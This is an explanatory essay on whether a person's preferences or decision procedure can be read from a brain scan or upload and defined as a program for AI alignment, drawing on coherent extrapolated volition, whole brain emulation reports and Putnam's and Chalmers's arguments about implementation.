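# Whether a person's decision procedure can be extracted from the brain and defined as a program

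## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment studies how to make an artificial intelligence pursue the goals people want it to. One difficulty, which comes before any engineering, is that nobody knows how to write those goals down. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reviewed the psychology of motivation, moral psychology and neuroeconomics and concluded that human values are complex and hard to specify. One proposal is to treat a person's brain, with everything stored in it, as a program that defines what the person wants, instead of describing those wants directly.

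The proposal is first a definition, so it can succeed or fail whether or not anyone ever scans a brain. To succeed, it must pick out one program as the person's, and that program must be enough to tell what the person wants. Both requirements are open to dispute.

The problem is clearest when the person has never considered the question. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the essay that started much of the debate, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined Fred, a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and asked what Fred would want the code of an AI to look like. Fred has no opinion, and to form one he would need years of schooling, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky added that if Fred's life had gone slightly differently, he would probably write a different AI. Yet Fred already has some preferences that bear on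 the question. He does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips.

Fred's brain contains that last answer, if at all, as a pocket calculator contains the product of two numbers that nobody has typed in. The brain stores no sentence about paperclips, but the answer follows from its machinery and the input. Unlike the calculator's product, which is the same whoever presses the keys, Fred's view on AI may well depend on who teaches him and in what order. So "what Fred would want" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies both the machinery and the course of lessons.

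### Program, policy and preference

A program, or algorithm, consists of a set of possible states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. The rule is a function f with f(s, x) = (s′, y), where s is the current state, x the input, s′ the next state and y the output. For a brain, x might be signals from the senses and y signals to the muscles.

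An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a program meant to reproduce a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Exolymph (2016), a newsletter, quotes the economist Robin Hanson's description of the process, which is to identify each unit of the brain, its internal state and its connections, then run the resulting model on a computer. Hanson says the model will respond to inputs with "the same sort of outputs", which is a looser standard than identical outputs. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book on machine intelligence, likewise treats copying as a matter of degree. It calls a very close copy an emulation, while an AI that borrows only a few key insights about brains might be very unlike a human being.

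A policy is a map from an agent's observations to its actions, or to the probabilities of those actions. It describes what a program does but not its inner states, so two programs can have the same policy even if one multiplies by repeated addition and the other looks up the product in a table.

A preference is what the agent is trying to bring about, as distinct from what it does. Economists and AI researchers often represent preferences by a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. This works only if the preferences are consistent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the example of a diner who picks onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. A utility function U for this diner would need U(onions) > U(pineapple)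 > U(mushrooms) > U(onions), which no numbers satisfy. Experiments in behavioural economics have produced circular preferences like these in real people, so a person can have preferences that no utility function represents. Yudkowsky conceded that human psychology does not run on utility functions.

An extraction procedure is any method that takes a description of a brain or of behaviour and returns a program or a preference. Arbital suggests several ways of helping someone with circular tastes, like the diner, and each is an extraction procedure. One could find out which topping the diner would choose from all three at once, measure which would give the most enjoyment, or work out what the diner would ask for after learning that these preferences are circular. These procedures may return different toppings.

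### A smoker who wants to stop

In January 2010 Vladimir Nesov, who was trying to work out what kind of mathematical object a preference is, put a question to other participants in an online discussion. What is the difference between an agent's preference, the strategy it will follow, and the whole of its algorithm? ("Strategy" here means policy.)

Suppose a smoker named Anna lights a cigarette nine times in ten when she has coffee in front of her, and says she wants to give up when a friend asks. Both are facts about her policy. Her preference, if what she says is true, is for a life without cigarettes. Her program is everything that produces the behaviour: the craving, the memory of her father's cough, the habit tied to the coffee, the belief that next week will be easier, and the rule by which all of these change during the day.

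If Anna gets through a month on nicotine patches, her policy changes but her preference stays the same. Ben enjoys smoking and tells people he means to stop because they like to hear it. He and Anna want opposite things, yet they act alike on every occasion that anyone has witnessed. Their policies still differ, because a policy also covers occasions that never arise. If each were offered a pill that abolishes the craving, Anna would take it and Ben would not. Records of behaviour cover only the occasions that did arise, so someone working from them could not tell the two policies apart.

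Nesov strongly suspected, but did not prove, that even the complete policy is not enough to determine an agent's preference. Many programs can share one policy, and he thought that how an agent computes its behaviour may bear on what it prefers, so an extraction procedure would have to examine the program itself. Even that would not obviously be enough, because a full description of Anna's program includes both the craving and the resolve, and an observer would still have to decide whether the craving belongs to her preference or gets in its way.

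Nesov ultimately wanted an algorithm that a machine could run. He still thought a theory of preference was necessary, because without one nobody could know whether the algorithm rested on human preference or on something else. His working idea was to treat a preference as a ranking of possible policies instead of possible worlds. Nobody knows the true laws of physics for certain, so a ranking of worlds might use concepts that match nothing real, whereas a program's possible inputs and outputs are at least definite.

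Wei Dai, another participant, asked how people would be better off with an AI built on this plan. It seemed to him that the AI would contain exact simulations of people, who would then build another AI to work out their preferences, and so on endlessly. Nesov answered that the AI would look for the best policy by the person's own ranking, not copy what the person does, and that a ranking can be definite before anyone has finished computing it. This avoids the regress, provided the ranking exists. But Nesov also acknowledged that he had never described how to extract the ranking from a person, so his proposal specifies only what to look for.

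### From volition to brain scans

These exchanges drew on a distinction Yudkowsky had made in 2004 between a decision and a volition. Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but in a plain sense he wants B, because he would have asked for B had he known. An extrapolated volition is what a person would want under such improved conditions. Arbital lists three kinds of improvement: knowing more facts, having considered more arguments, and having greater self-knowledge, with some added self-control. People often make small extrapolations for each other, as when someone sent to the refrigerator for orange juice finds none and brings back lemonade.

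Extrapolating a person's volition beyond simple cases requires a method. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody has a display on the back of the neck that shows their volition, so some procedure must construct it. He suggested that the procedure might start from a complete readout of the brain's state. He also warned that calling a process "volition-extrapolating" does not guarantee that it extrapolates volition, since the label could be attached to a process that pictures a person as a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

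One reason to examine the brain rather than ask people what they want is that their answers can mislead. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Fred, who has decided to kill a man named Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. Suppose an inspection of Fred's mind showed that he simply hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalisation. Suppose it also showed that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would then leave the killing out of Fred's volition, although Fred's own testimony would have supported including it.

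In blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky turned this into a requirement that the chain of causes that gives an AI its goal should start from the state of human brains. The AI might scan the brains neuron by neuron, or infer their state from outward behaviour. It should not take its goal from people's guesses about their own morals, which he regarded as a noisy and destructive filter.

A forum participant with a background in software testing asked how anyone would check the result. If the machine reports that a man really wants to kill his father, and he denies it, the machine might be right about what he wants or it might have a bug. The reply was that confidence would have to come from theory, with tests where possible. The tester thought this was a fairly good argument if it meant that one could prove in advance that the machine was a competent scientist and then spot-check its findings. Such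 a proof would support the machine's predictions about the man's brain, but it would not establish that any particular thing the machine found there should be called what he wants.

### Porter's three steps and the worm

By 2012 much of the discussion had moved from using brains as evidence to using uploads as workers. Some thoughtful people would be simulated, given centuries of subjective time, and left to solve the problem. Mitchell Porter thought this a daydream and restated what he took to be the original programme. Researchers would first find out exactly how human beings make choices, then idealise that decision procedure according to its own criteria, and only then build an AI with the result as its value system. He assigned the first step to cognitive neuroscience and the second to reflective decision theory, which concerns how an agent should assess and revise its own way of deciding.

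The phrase "according to its own criteria" is important because it determines whose standards are used to idealise a program. Anna's program includes a judgement that the craving should not run her life, so an idealised version would give the craving less influence, on her authority and not a doctor's. This assumes that the criteria exist to be found and do not conflict with one another.

Porter's example was an AI friendly to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode with about 300 neurons, whose connections biologists have mapped. One would work out the worm's utility function or decision procedure, decide how to combine the interests of many worms, and build the machine. He expected the human case to be far harder, with new factors at the first two stages, but he saw no fundamental difference. The choice of animal helps his argument because a worm can't report what it wants, so an investigator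 has to find out by analysis what it wants, if anything.

The worm is a harder case than it looks, though. When the same idea came up elsewhere in these forums, one participant doubted that so simple an animal has an overall goal encoded in its nervous system, since it would gain little from one. Another proposed that its goal is to make more copies of its genome. A third thought a successful AI would fill the universe with well-fed worms, and accepted that this was an interpretation. A wiring diagram does not fully specify a program, so better data might narrow the disagreement somewhat, but it is hard to see what measurement would show whether the worm's goal is to be well fed or to copy its genome.

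Other people wanted to simulate the worm, including davidad (2012), who took up the project in *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience*, a post also titled "Uploading Worms". Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, proposed biophysically realistic simulations of the worm, the fruit fly and the zebrafish as platforms for AI research. A perfect simulation of the worm would predict all its behaviour, but someone who wanted to help the worm would still have to work out what counts as helping it.

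### Extracting a preference and running a person

People debating this question often confuse two projects. One extracts a preference by analysing the person's program and returning a description of what the person is trying to bring about. The other runs the program, asks it questions, and accepts its answers.

Extraction needs a theory of what makes something in a program a preference, and no agreed theory exists. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, says that nobody knows how to determine the content of a system's values from its physical or computational structure, and counts this among the philosophical problems of the whole field. Choosing an extraction procedure may also be circular. If the right procedure depends on people's preferences, and nobody knows those preferences precisely before extracting them, it is unclear how anyone could choose the procedure. The participant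 who raised this in the 2010 discussion soon doubted that it was a real problem, because knowing what kind of object a preference is might reveal what a correct procedure must be like. That is possible, but it would require the missing theory.

Running the person avoids the need for the theory. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) worked out a version that relies on a mathematical definition of a person, places that person in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopts whatever values they eventually settle on. He thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Porter objected that no such scheme amounts to a plan, because each assumes two enormously powerful functions, one that makes a causal model of a researcher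 and one that gets the model to solve the problem. A defender answered that people at least had a way to approach the indirect problem, and that he would gladly switch to the direct problem if Porter found a way to approach it. That was a reasonable claim about where work could start in 2012, but it doesn't address what the replies are worth.

An upload's replies to questions are only more behaviour. If asked whether they want to smoke, an upload of Anna will say what Anna would say, and an upload of Ben will give the polite falsehood that Ben would give. A long period of reflection under good conditions might bring out the truth, or it might change what either of them wants.

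The two projects are easy to confuse partly because coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan for combining the extrapolated volitions of all humankind, draws on both. The plan is to read a person's brain and then work out what they would want after learning and growing. Arbital now describes this as far too hard a target for a first advanced AI. Yudkowsky insisted from the start that the initial procedure must be well defined in an engineering sense, because the process needs something to start from. This requirement applies to both extraction and running, since nobody can search Fred's program for a preference, or have Fred's upload learn and grow, before settling which states, inputs and outputs make up the program.

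## What must be fixed before a brain counts as a program

To write Anna's brain as a program, an engineer would have to fill in every part of the definition: the states S, the starting state s₀, the inputs X, the outputs Y and the transition rule. Brains are noisy, so it is safer to let the rule return probabilities instead of a single next state and output:

P(s′, y | s, x)

The rule gives the probability that a brain in state s, on receiving input x, moves to state s′ and gives output y. It is deterministic if, for every s and x, one pair (s′, y) has probability 1. Together with the starting state s₀, the rule determines the probability of each output sequence given each input sequence, and therefore Anna's policy.

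The notation requires that, given s and x, no further fact about Anna's past can change the probabilities. An engineer who recorded only the electrical activity of her neurons would violate this requirement, because the same electrical state and the same cup of coffee could lead to different behaviour depending on how much nicotine was in her blood. The nicotine would have to be included in the state, treated as an input, or counted as chance. The same choice arises for everything else that affects her, and different choices give different programs.

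*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives a deterministic version of the definition. One system simulates another if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the other if its update rule is also the same, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

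All of this assumes that a computer can calculate the rule. Chalmers (2014) makes this assumption explicit in *Mind Uploading*, noting that if a neuron responded to its inputs in a way that no computation could reproduce, no program could match the brain part for part. Sandberg and Bostrom make a slightly weaker assumption, allowing for uncomputable processes in the brain as long as these have no relevant effect on behaviour.

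### Where the person stops

Sandberg and Bostrom assume "brain-centredness", meaning that accurate behaviour requires simulating the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the question as open. Experts disagree about whether an emulation should cover the entire body and nervous system, the brain alone, or only a region such as the cortex, and about whether it should include hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the diffusion of signalling molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues set the minimum for an emulation at roughly all the body's neurons, and for a "whole brain" model at 90% of the brain's neurons. The 90% threshold is a useful convention for comparing projects, but the missing 10% could include the neurons that keep Anna breathing.

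Chalmers's perfect upload has a computational element for each neuron, and others for the non-neural parts "to the extent that these are relevant". The qualification is reasonable, but which parts it includes depends on what they have to be relevant to. Chalmers was asking about consciousness, and someone asking what Anna wants might need to include different parts.

Formally, the boundary can be drawn anywhere, provided that everything crossing it counts as input or output. If it is drawn at the skull, adrenaline is an input, but if it is drawn at the skin, the adrenal glands are part of the program's state. An engineer could even include the sister who hides Anna's cigarettes, which would make it a program for two people. These programs behave the same as long as Anna's surroundings don't change, but differ when somebody moves them to a new setting. Every plan to teach an upload more facts,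 or give it centuries to reflect, would involve such a move. If adrenaline is an input, the people running the upload have to supply it, so they decide how frightened she can get.

Experiments can show how much crosses a given boundary and how strongly it affects behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of essential variables a strictly empirical question, which is true once someone has specified what the variables are essential for. Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with brain emulation, says that the intended goal of an emulation determines the resolution it needs and the criteria for success.

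### How fine the description should be

The level of description must also be fixed. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels. At level 1 the brain is a set of modules that process high-level information, at level 4 a network of neurons that fire, at level 6 a set of compartments with concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals, and at level 11 a quantum system. In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected an emulation to need a level between 4 and 6, though two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first.

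A coarse description of a system gives a program only if the coarse states have their own transition rule. Let c be a map that assigns each fine-grained state s a coarse state c(s), as an engineer does when reading a chip's voltages as zeros and ones. The coarse states have such a rule only if any two fine-grained states with the same c(s) lead to the same probabilities for the next coarse state and output. A working computer meets this condition because a slightly high voltage and a slightly low one both count as a 1 and lead to the same next bits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Turbulent fluids lack it, but lasers have it, so a physicist can predict the growth and decay of a laser's light without following the atoms.

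We don't know whether brains have a clean separation of scales, or at what level. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible without it. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so very small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. That result counts against descriptions coarser than the neuron, but it is compatible with a clean separation at a finer scale, for instance between individual molecules and their concentrations.

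Even if researchers found the right level of detail, they would still have to discover the rule. In MIRI's 2014 interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, Koene, who took part in the workshop, complained that its white paper dealt almost entirely with acquiring structural data. It did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out how an unknown system operates by observing it. He thought this problem was fundamental to the question of how much detail is needed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the problem persists. Passive recordings of neural activity often fail to determine a model's parameters uniquely, so these researchers want experiments that deliberately disturb particular neurons and record what follows.

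If nobody has to run the program, its definition can describe the brain particle by particle, even if running it would take an absurd amount of computation. Sandberg and Bostrom think that simulating every particle in the brain would plausibly be enough to reproduce its behaviour. But a list of particles doesn't identify cravings, so an extraction procedure that starts from such a list has much more left to do.

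### Inputs, outputs and the time step

The engineer must also choose an interface. Anna's visual input could be light on the retina or signals in the optic nerve, and her output could be signals to muscles, movements, or typed words. If only typed words count as output, the program can include her answers to questions but not gestures such as a shrug. The set X will usually also contain inputs that Anna could never receive, such as optic-nerve signals that no eye would send. Her brain would respond to these, perhaps with a seizure, and a careful engineer has to specify whether that response counts as part of her policy.

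Every interface needs a translator between the program and the world, and the translator can do some of the computation. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) note in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that two algorithms that do the same calculations but format the results differently may not count as one algorithm, because the formatting might involve considerable computation. At the extreme, a decoder could contain a full model of Anna and make no use of the device it was supposedly decoding. Sandberg and Bostrom guard against this by requiring that an emulation's outputs not match merely because of the form of its output function. They set no limit on how much the output function may compute, and without one it is hard to say which program a physical brain is running.

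Brains have no clock that divides their activity into steps, so the engineer has to choose a step length. Each level of description has a natural time scale. Zanichelli and colleagues require steps of microseconds or less for a minimal emulation, which is short enough to capture fast processes inside cells.

The time step also determines what the program contains. Blass and colleagues work with a definition that identifies an algorithm by its states, initial states and transition function, and leaves out how the work within a step is done. Their example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Given 48 and 18, the division version computes the remainders 12, 6 and 0, and returns 6. The subtraction version reaches the same answer through the pairs (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and (6, 6). A single division step can replace several subtractions, so the states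 of the division version don't show them.

If each step of the program covered ten seconds, the rule could take Anna from the smell of coffee to a lit cigarette in one step. Even if the probabilities were exactly right, the program would not represent the struggle between her craving and her resolve, so an extraction procedure that looked for her preference in the program's workings would have nothing to examine.

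### What counts as chance

Strict copying of a brain is almost certainly impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a system of only three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until two copies behave differently. They propose a softer standard, which is that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The brain already contains a good deal of noise and meaningful states develop in spite of it, so such a model would produce something the original brain might well have done.

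An engineer can include the noise in the program by putting probabilities into the transition rule, or by keeping the rule deterministic and giving it random numbers as an extra input. Both methods give the same policy. Averaging the noise away is simpler but changes the person, because someone who usually says yes would then always say yes.

People often change their answers to the same question. Jenke and King (*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, 2026) asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with a few other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% gave a different answer the second time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Better wording hardly reduced the figure, and Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to what they call intrinsic human stochasticity.

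How much of this inconsistency is chance depends on what the program leaves out. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* (2026), a trade-press account of the study, people who were very preoccupied before the survey were 13 percentage points more likely to be inconsistent. Instability was close to 50% when respondents had two seconds to answer and 26% when they had six. A program that includes preoccupation in its state and the deadline in its input can predict some of what would look like noise in a program without them. Nobody knows how much noise would remain if the program described every synapse.

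### The brain and its data

A system's behaviour does not determine a single way to divide it into program and data. This is a problem for the natural idea that a brain is an algorithm running on stored memories, and that one could extract the algorithm without the memories, as one can separate a word processor from its documents.

Suppose one engineer describes Anna with a general table-reader and a file of a thousand rows, each giving a situation and what she does in it. The table-reader finds the matching row and prints the action. Another engineer uses no file and writes a specialised program with a thousand instructions, such as "if there is coffee and nobody else is home, light a cigarette". If U is the table-reader, d its file and q the specialised program, then U(d, x) = q(x) for every situation x. Pasting the file into the code turns the first description into the second, and an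 engineer could also paste in only half of it. Anna's behaviour therefore doesn't determine where the program ends and the data begins. Choosing the shortest total description wouldn't determine it either, because the combined length of code and file stays about the same in every version.

Blass and colleagues give an example in which a step-by-step procedure turns into a table with no obvious break. A decision tree contains 63 yes/no questions, but each path passes through only six. One program follows the path and evaluates each question only when it gets there. Another evaluates all 63 at the start and looks up the result in an enormous table. A series of programs lies between these two, each of which evaluates the first k questions, uses a table for that part of the tree, and goes on step by step from there. Each program seems to differ from the next only in bookkeeping, but the programs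 at the two ends seem to be different algorithms.

Sandberg and Bostrom propose describing a brain with a database of low-level facts and local rules for updating them. The strength of every synapse is data, while the rules describe how neurons in general behave and are the same for Anna and Ben. An engineer could instead build the wiring and synapses into the rules and treat only the momentary firing of neurons as data. That works for a second or two, until Anna learns something and her synapses change. A complete description therefore needs a further rule for updating the synapses, which makes their strengths part of the data again.

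Anything that can change during the period of interest belongs in the state, and over a human life that includes nearly everything. Zanichelli and colleagues require a minimal emulation to include the growth and pruning of connections, and they grade models by whether learning lasts for seconds, days or years. Anna's program therefore has to include her starting state, because the update rules alone would not describe any particular person.

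Every division gives the same predictions about Anna, but the choice between them matters for proposals to extrapolate a person's volition, which would correct her beliefs and leave the rest of her alone. Her memory of her father's cough is a record of a fact, and it is also part of how she decides whether to light a cigarette. The formal definition doesn't separate these two roles, so separating them requires a theory of belief and preference.

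A related question is whether the two engineers wrote down the same algorithm. Counting programs as the same whenever they give the same outputs is too generous, since multiplying by repeated addition would then be the same algorithm as looking up the product. Requiring identical code is too strict. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, looks for a relation between these extremes, though Blass and colleagues quote his admission that sameness is "really a subjective decision". They conclude that different purposes call for different notions of sameness and that no single notion suits them all. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), a later paper with the same title as theirs, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance, based on chains of changes that preserve what a program computes. A distance avoids a sudden switch from "same" to "different" between neighbouring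 programs, but somebody would still have to decide how far a program can be from Anna's and still count as the same.

### When a copy is good enough

Suppose that whenever someone asks Anna whether she wants to stop smoking, she answers "yes" with probability 0.9. A perfect copy in the same state also answers "yes" with probability 0.9, independently of her. Both answer "yes" with probability 0.9² = 0.81 and both answer "no" with probability 0.1² = 0.01, so they agree only 82% of the time. A crude copy that always answers "yes" would agree with her 90% of the time, so anyone who graded copies by counting matching answers would prefer it to the perfect copy.

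The test has to compare probabilities. One option is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability of "yes" and the actual answer, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. If a person says "yes" 90% of the time, a copy that gives the probability as 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 on average. A copy that gives it as 1 scores 0.10, so the accurate copy scores slightly better. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used this score for 200 of the people it simulated with language models. Participants also repeated the survey after two weeks, and matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. A model can therefore fall well short of 100% agreement without being wrong about the person.

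Copies that are too consistent already exist. PPC Land reports that Jenke and King put their survey questions to 1,500 artificial respondents generated by a language model, and that these respondents changed their answers far less than people did when asked again.

Distinguishing the crude copy from Anna takes many trials. If her probability of saying "yes" is 0.9, there is still about a 1% chance that she will say it 44 times in a row. No one could collect 44 independent answers from her, because she would remember the question. An experimenter can restart an upload from s₀ as often as necessary, and so can measure the copy's probabilities in a way that isn't possible with Anna's.

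A comparison between a brain and a program must also cover whole sequences of answers to whole sequences of inputs, because matching the probabilities one question at a time is not enough. Suppose a man is equally likely to favour or oppose a new road, and always gives the same view when the question is reworded. A copy that tossed a fresh coin each time would have the right probability for each question but would contradict itself half the time.

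The definition must also fix how closely the program should match the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom ask that the activity of an "individual brain emulation" resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's. An upload of Anna could meet this standard and still have cravings of the wrong strength, as long as it remained more like her than like anyone else. A stricter criterion in the same list is that people who know the original person cannot tell whether that person or the emulation is answering.

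In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky (2016) argues that no purely technical standard will settle whether a program adequately simulates a brain. He imagines telling an AI to upload a person and wanting the upload to be sane. He counts a simulation as adequate if using it in place of the brain gives nearly the same expected value, whatever one wanted the brain for. Chaos rules out an exact match, so someone has to decide which differences matter. For example, one could describe the brain as computing whether its synapses have been active an odd or an even number of times. A good upload would get that wrong almost at once, but the error wouldn't matter because nobody values getting it right.

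Yudkowsky hoped to find a stricter notion, "faithful" simulation, that would rule out the harmful changes, along with many harmless ones. Ideally, the AI could check it on neurons and small groups of neurons, without creating and then ending whole simulated people. But local checks can miss errors that all go in the same direction, as in Yudkowsky's example of an upload whose synapses all release slightly too much serotonin. If each of a million synapses is off by one unit in a random direction, the errors add up to about a thousand units. If they are all off by one unit in the same direction, the errors add up to a million, even though the error at each synapse is no larger.

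In a comment on the essay, Christiano proposed a behavioural standard under which a model is adequate if it is hard to tell from the original by inputs and outputs alone, even for a judge as capable as the system that built the model. A model can meet this standard even if the brain is chaotic, because the judge cannot identify the model by a divergence that the real brain might equally have shown. Christiano thought that a powerful AI would probably find it easy to detect the differences that mattered, but he expected Yudkowsky to consider this far too hard to count on.

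The right standard depends on how the program will be used. Christiano's test checks for the right thing if someone plans to run the upload and accept its answers, provided that the test covers the situations in which the upload will think. Someone who plans to analyse the program for a preference needs more than this test, because it cannot distinguish programs that share a policy. Christiano doubted that giving the judge measurements from inside the brain would help much, but they are necessary if Nesov was right that a preference may depend on how the behaviour is produced.

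### Small errors in a mind

A participant in the online forums suggested that brains, like values, may be fragile. A description of values with one piece missing can lead to something nobody wants, which is why people hoped to define values through a brain instead. But a small dose of LSD can convince someone that the world will end in four hours, and damage to part of the prefrontal cortex can change a person's moral judgements. So the shortest description of a brain that would go on acting as that person acts may be as hard to get right as a description of the values themselves.

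Other participants thought the danger was exaggerated. One agreed that damage to certain networks can have extreme consequences, but noted that scientists are still poor at predicting how an injury will affect a particular person. Another found it remarkable how much damage brains withstand.

Christiano replied that sensitivity to small errors makes a person easier to specify. If a slight error in a model leads to strange behaviour, the model will make bad predictions and observations will soon rule it out. He noted that randomly flipping bits in a computer's memory will probably stop it working, but this hardly affects predictions about a computer whose bits nobody is flipping. He also thought that a description of a mind should not have to specify a person's values directly. It could be used to direct a machine to do what people want, and to ask them when the time comes, which is a less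 fragile target.

The reply is sound for errors that affect observed behaviour. If a wrong model gives each observed answer, on average, nine-tenths of the probability that the right model does, then after a hundred answers the evidence favours the right model by more than 37,000 to 1. But if the two models give the same probabilities for everything observed so far, a million more answers of the same kind will not distinguish them. For example, if an excess of simulated serotonin took years to alter Anna's character, a month of her answers might not reveal it.

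## Whether a physical brain runs one program or many

Suppose an engineer has written down a program for Anna. We can still ask whether her brain runs that program and whether it also runs others. Philosophers say that a physical system *implements* a program when it runs that program. If every brain implements every program, the phrase "the program that Anna's brain runs" fits every program equally well, and nobody can use it to define what she wants.

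### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The best-known argument that implementation really is this cheap comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He claimed that every ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings can affect, implements every finite automaton without input. Such an automaton is a program with finitely many states that simply runs from one to the next. The argument has three premises:

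1. A system implements the program over some period if a map from its physical states to the program's states makes the two sequences match, with each physical state causing the next.
2. An ordinary open system is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering it.
3. The map may group physical states in any way.

Suppose a cup of coffee cooling on Anna's table is in the exact physical states s₁, s₂ and s₃ at three successive minutes, and a program alternates between two states in the order A, B, A. We can define a as "s₁ or s₃" and b as "s₂", then map a to A and b to B. Under this map, the coffee runs the program. By the second premise the three physical states all differ, so the map never has to give one state two labels. The same method works for any two-state program, because the 2³ = 8 ways to put two labels on three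 states cover every three-step sequence such a program could go through. If A means craving a cigarette and B means resolve, this map gives the coffee the same sequence as Anna's wavering, and a map that labels all three states A gives it constant craving.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) describes Putnam's own example, which covered a seven-minute period and could have used a rock. John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in less detail. He said that under the right interpretation the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because computational descriptions depend on an observer and are not intrinsic to physics.

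A rock has no input or output devices, and Putnam accepted that his result does not extend directly to programs with inputs and outputs. But he claimed that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every program that would produce them. This claim is weaker but more damaging here, because if everything with Anna's policy implements every program with that policy, her program adds nothing to her policy, and her preference cannot depend on it in the way Nesov suspected.

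On Econlib in 2012, the economist Bryan Caplan raised a popular version of the objection against uploading. He complained that Robin Hanson used "signal processor" so broadly that a rock qualifies, since by moving or staying put it processes signals about the mass and distance of other objects. Calling the mind a signal processor would then be true but uninformative. One commenter replied that rocks are not signal processors in Hanson's sense because they lack the combination of high input impedance and low output impedance, which roughly means drawing little from what drives them while strongly driving what comes next. This is the right kind of reply because it adds a physical condition that some things fail.

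### What the rock lacks

Chalmers's conditions are more general. He accepts the second premise and doesn't object to odd groupings of states, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural ones. He rejects the first premise because it covers only what actually happened. For a system to implement a program, he requires that if it were in a state mapped to A, however it got there, it would go on to a state mapped to B.

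The coffee fails this test in two ways. First, if someone had opened a window after the first minute, the coffee would have gone from s₁ to some state other than s₂, and the map assigns that state no label. Second, the program may have states that never came up. Suppose it includes C, panic, which leads to D, a call to Anna's sister. Nothing in the coffee corresponds to C, and a state chosen to stand for C might not lead to one that stands for D. Putnam's map reproduces a *trace* of the program, the record of a single run, and many different programs can produce the same trace.

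In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answered Chalmers by defending a weaker claim, that every open system implements the trace of a program over a finite period. That may matter for theories on which a mind's experience depends only on what actually happens in it. It gives little help in working out what Anna wants, because she differed from Ben in how she would respond to a pill that nobody had offered either of them.

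Chalmers found that his own first conditions for implementing an automaton were still too easy to meet. Under them, a system implements every automaton that takes no input if it has a clock, which goes through its states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. One dial setting can stand for the run that took place and the others for runs that did not. He concluded that automata without input have too little structure to describe a mind, since each state has only one possible successor.

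A program that takes input can branch, but a similar trick works if the system also records every input. Each history of inputs then leaves the system in a different physical state, which we can label with whatever state the program would have reached. Consider a device that outputs zero whatever number it receives. If it has a dial and records its inputs, it implements a program that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way. By the same reasoning, a person who carried a video camera and a dial would implement every automaton with the right inputs and outputs, which is nearly Putnam's second claim.

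Chalmers's solution was to describe the state as a list of parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, the state is a vector [S¹, …, Sⁿ], and a rule gives each part's next value from the current values of the parts and the input. A physical system implements the automaton only if each part corresponds to a separate region and every combination of values, including those that never occur, would lead to the right next combination. Suppose a network has 300 parts, about as many as the worm has neurons, and each part has two values. Someone describing it would choose physical states for only 600 part-values, but those choices would have to give the right successor for all 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. A rock or a wall therefore has no realistic chance of implementing such an automaton.

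This answers the claim that every physical system runs every program, though Chalmers points out problems. A system in which every part stored the whole previous state of all the parts would still wrongly pass the test. With three parts, it would grow by a factor of 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, in a hundred steps, so it could not exist for long, but he would prefer a definition that excluded it. The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, since an ordinary computer can move an item of data around its memory. Without some such requirement, however, the vector adds nothing, and the old tricks for matching a system to a program work again.

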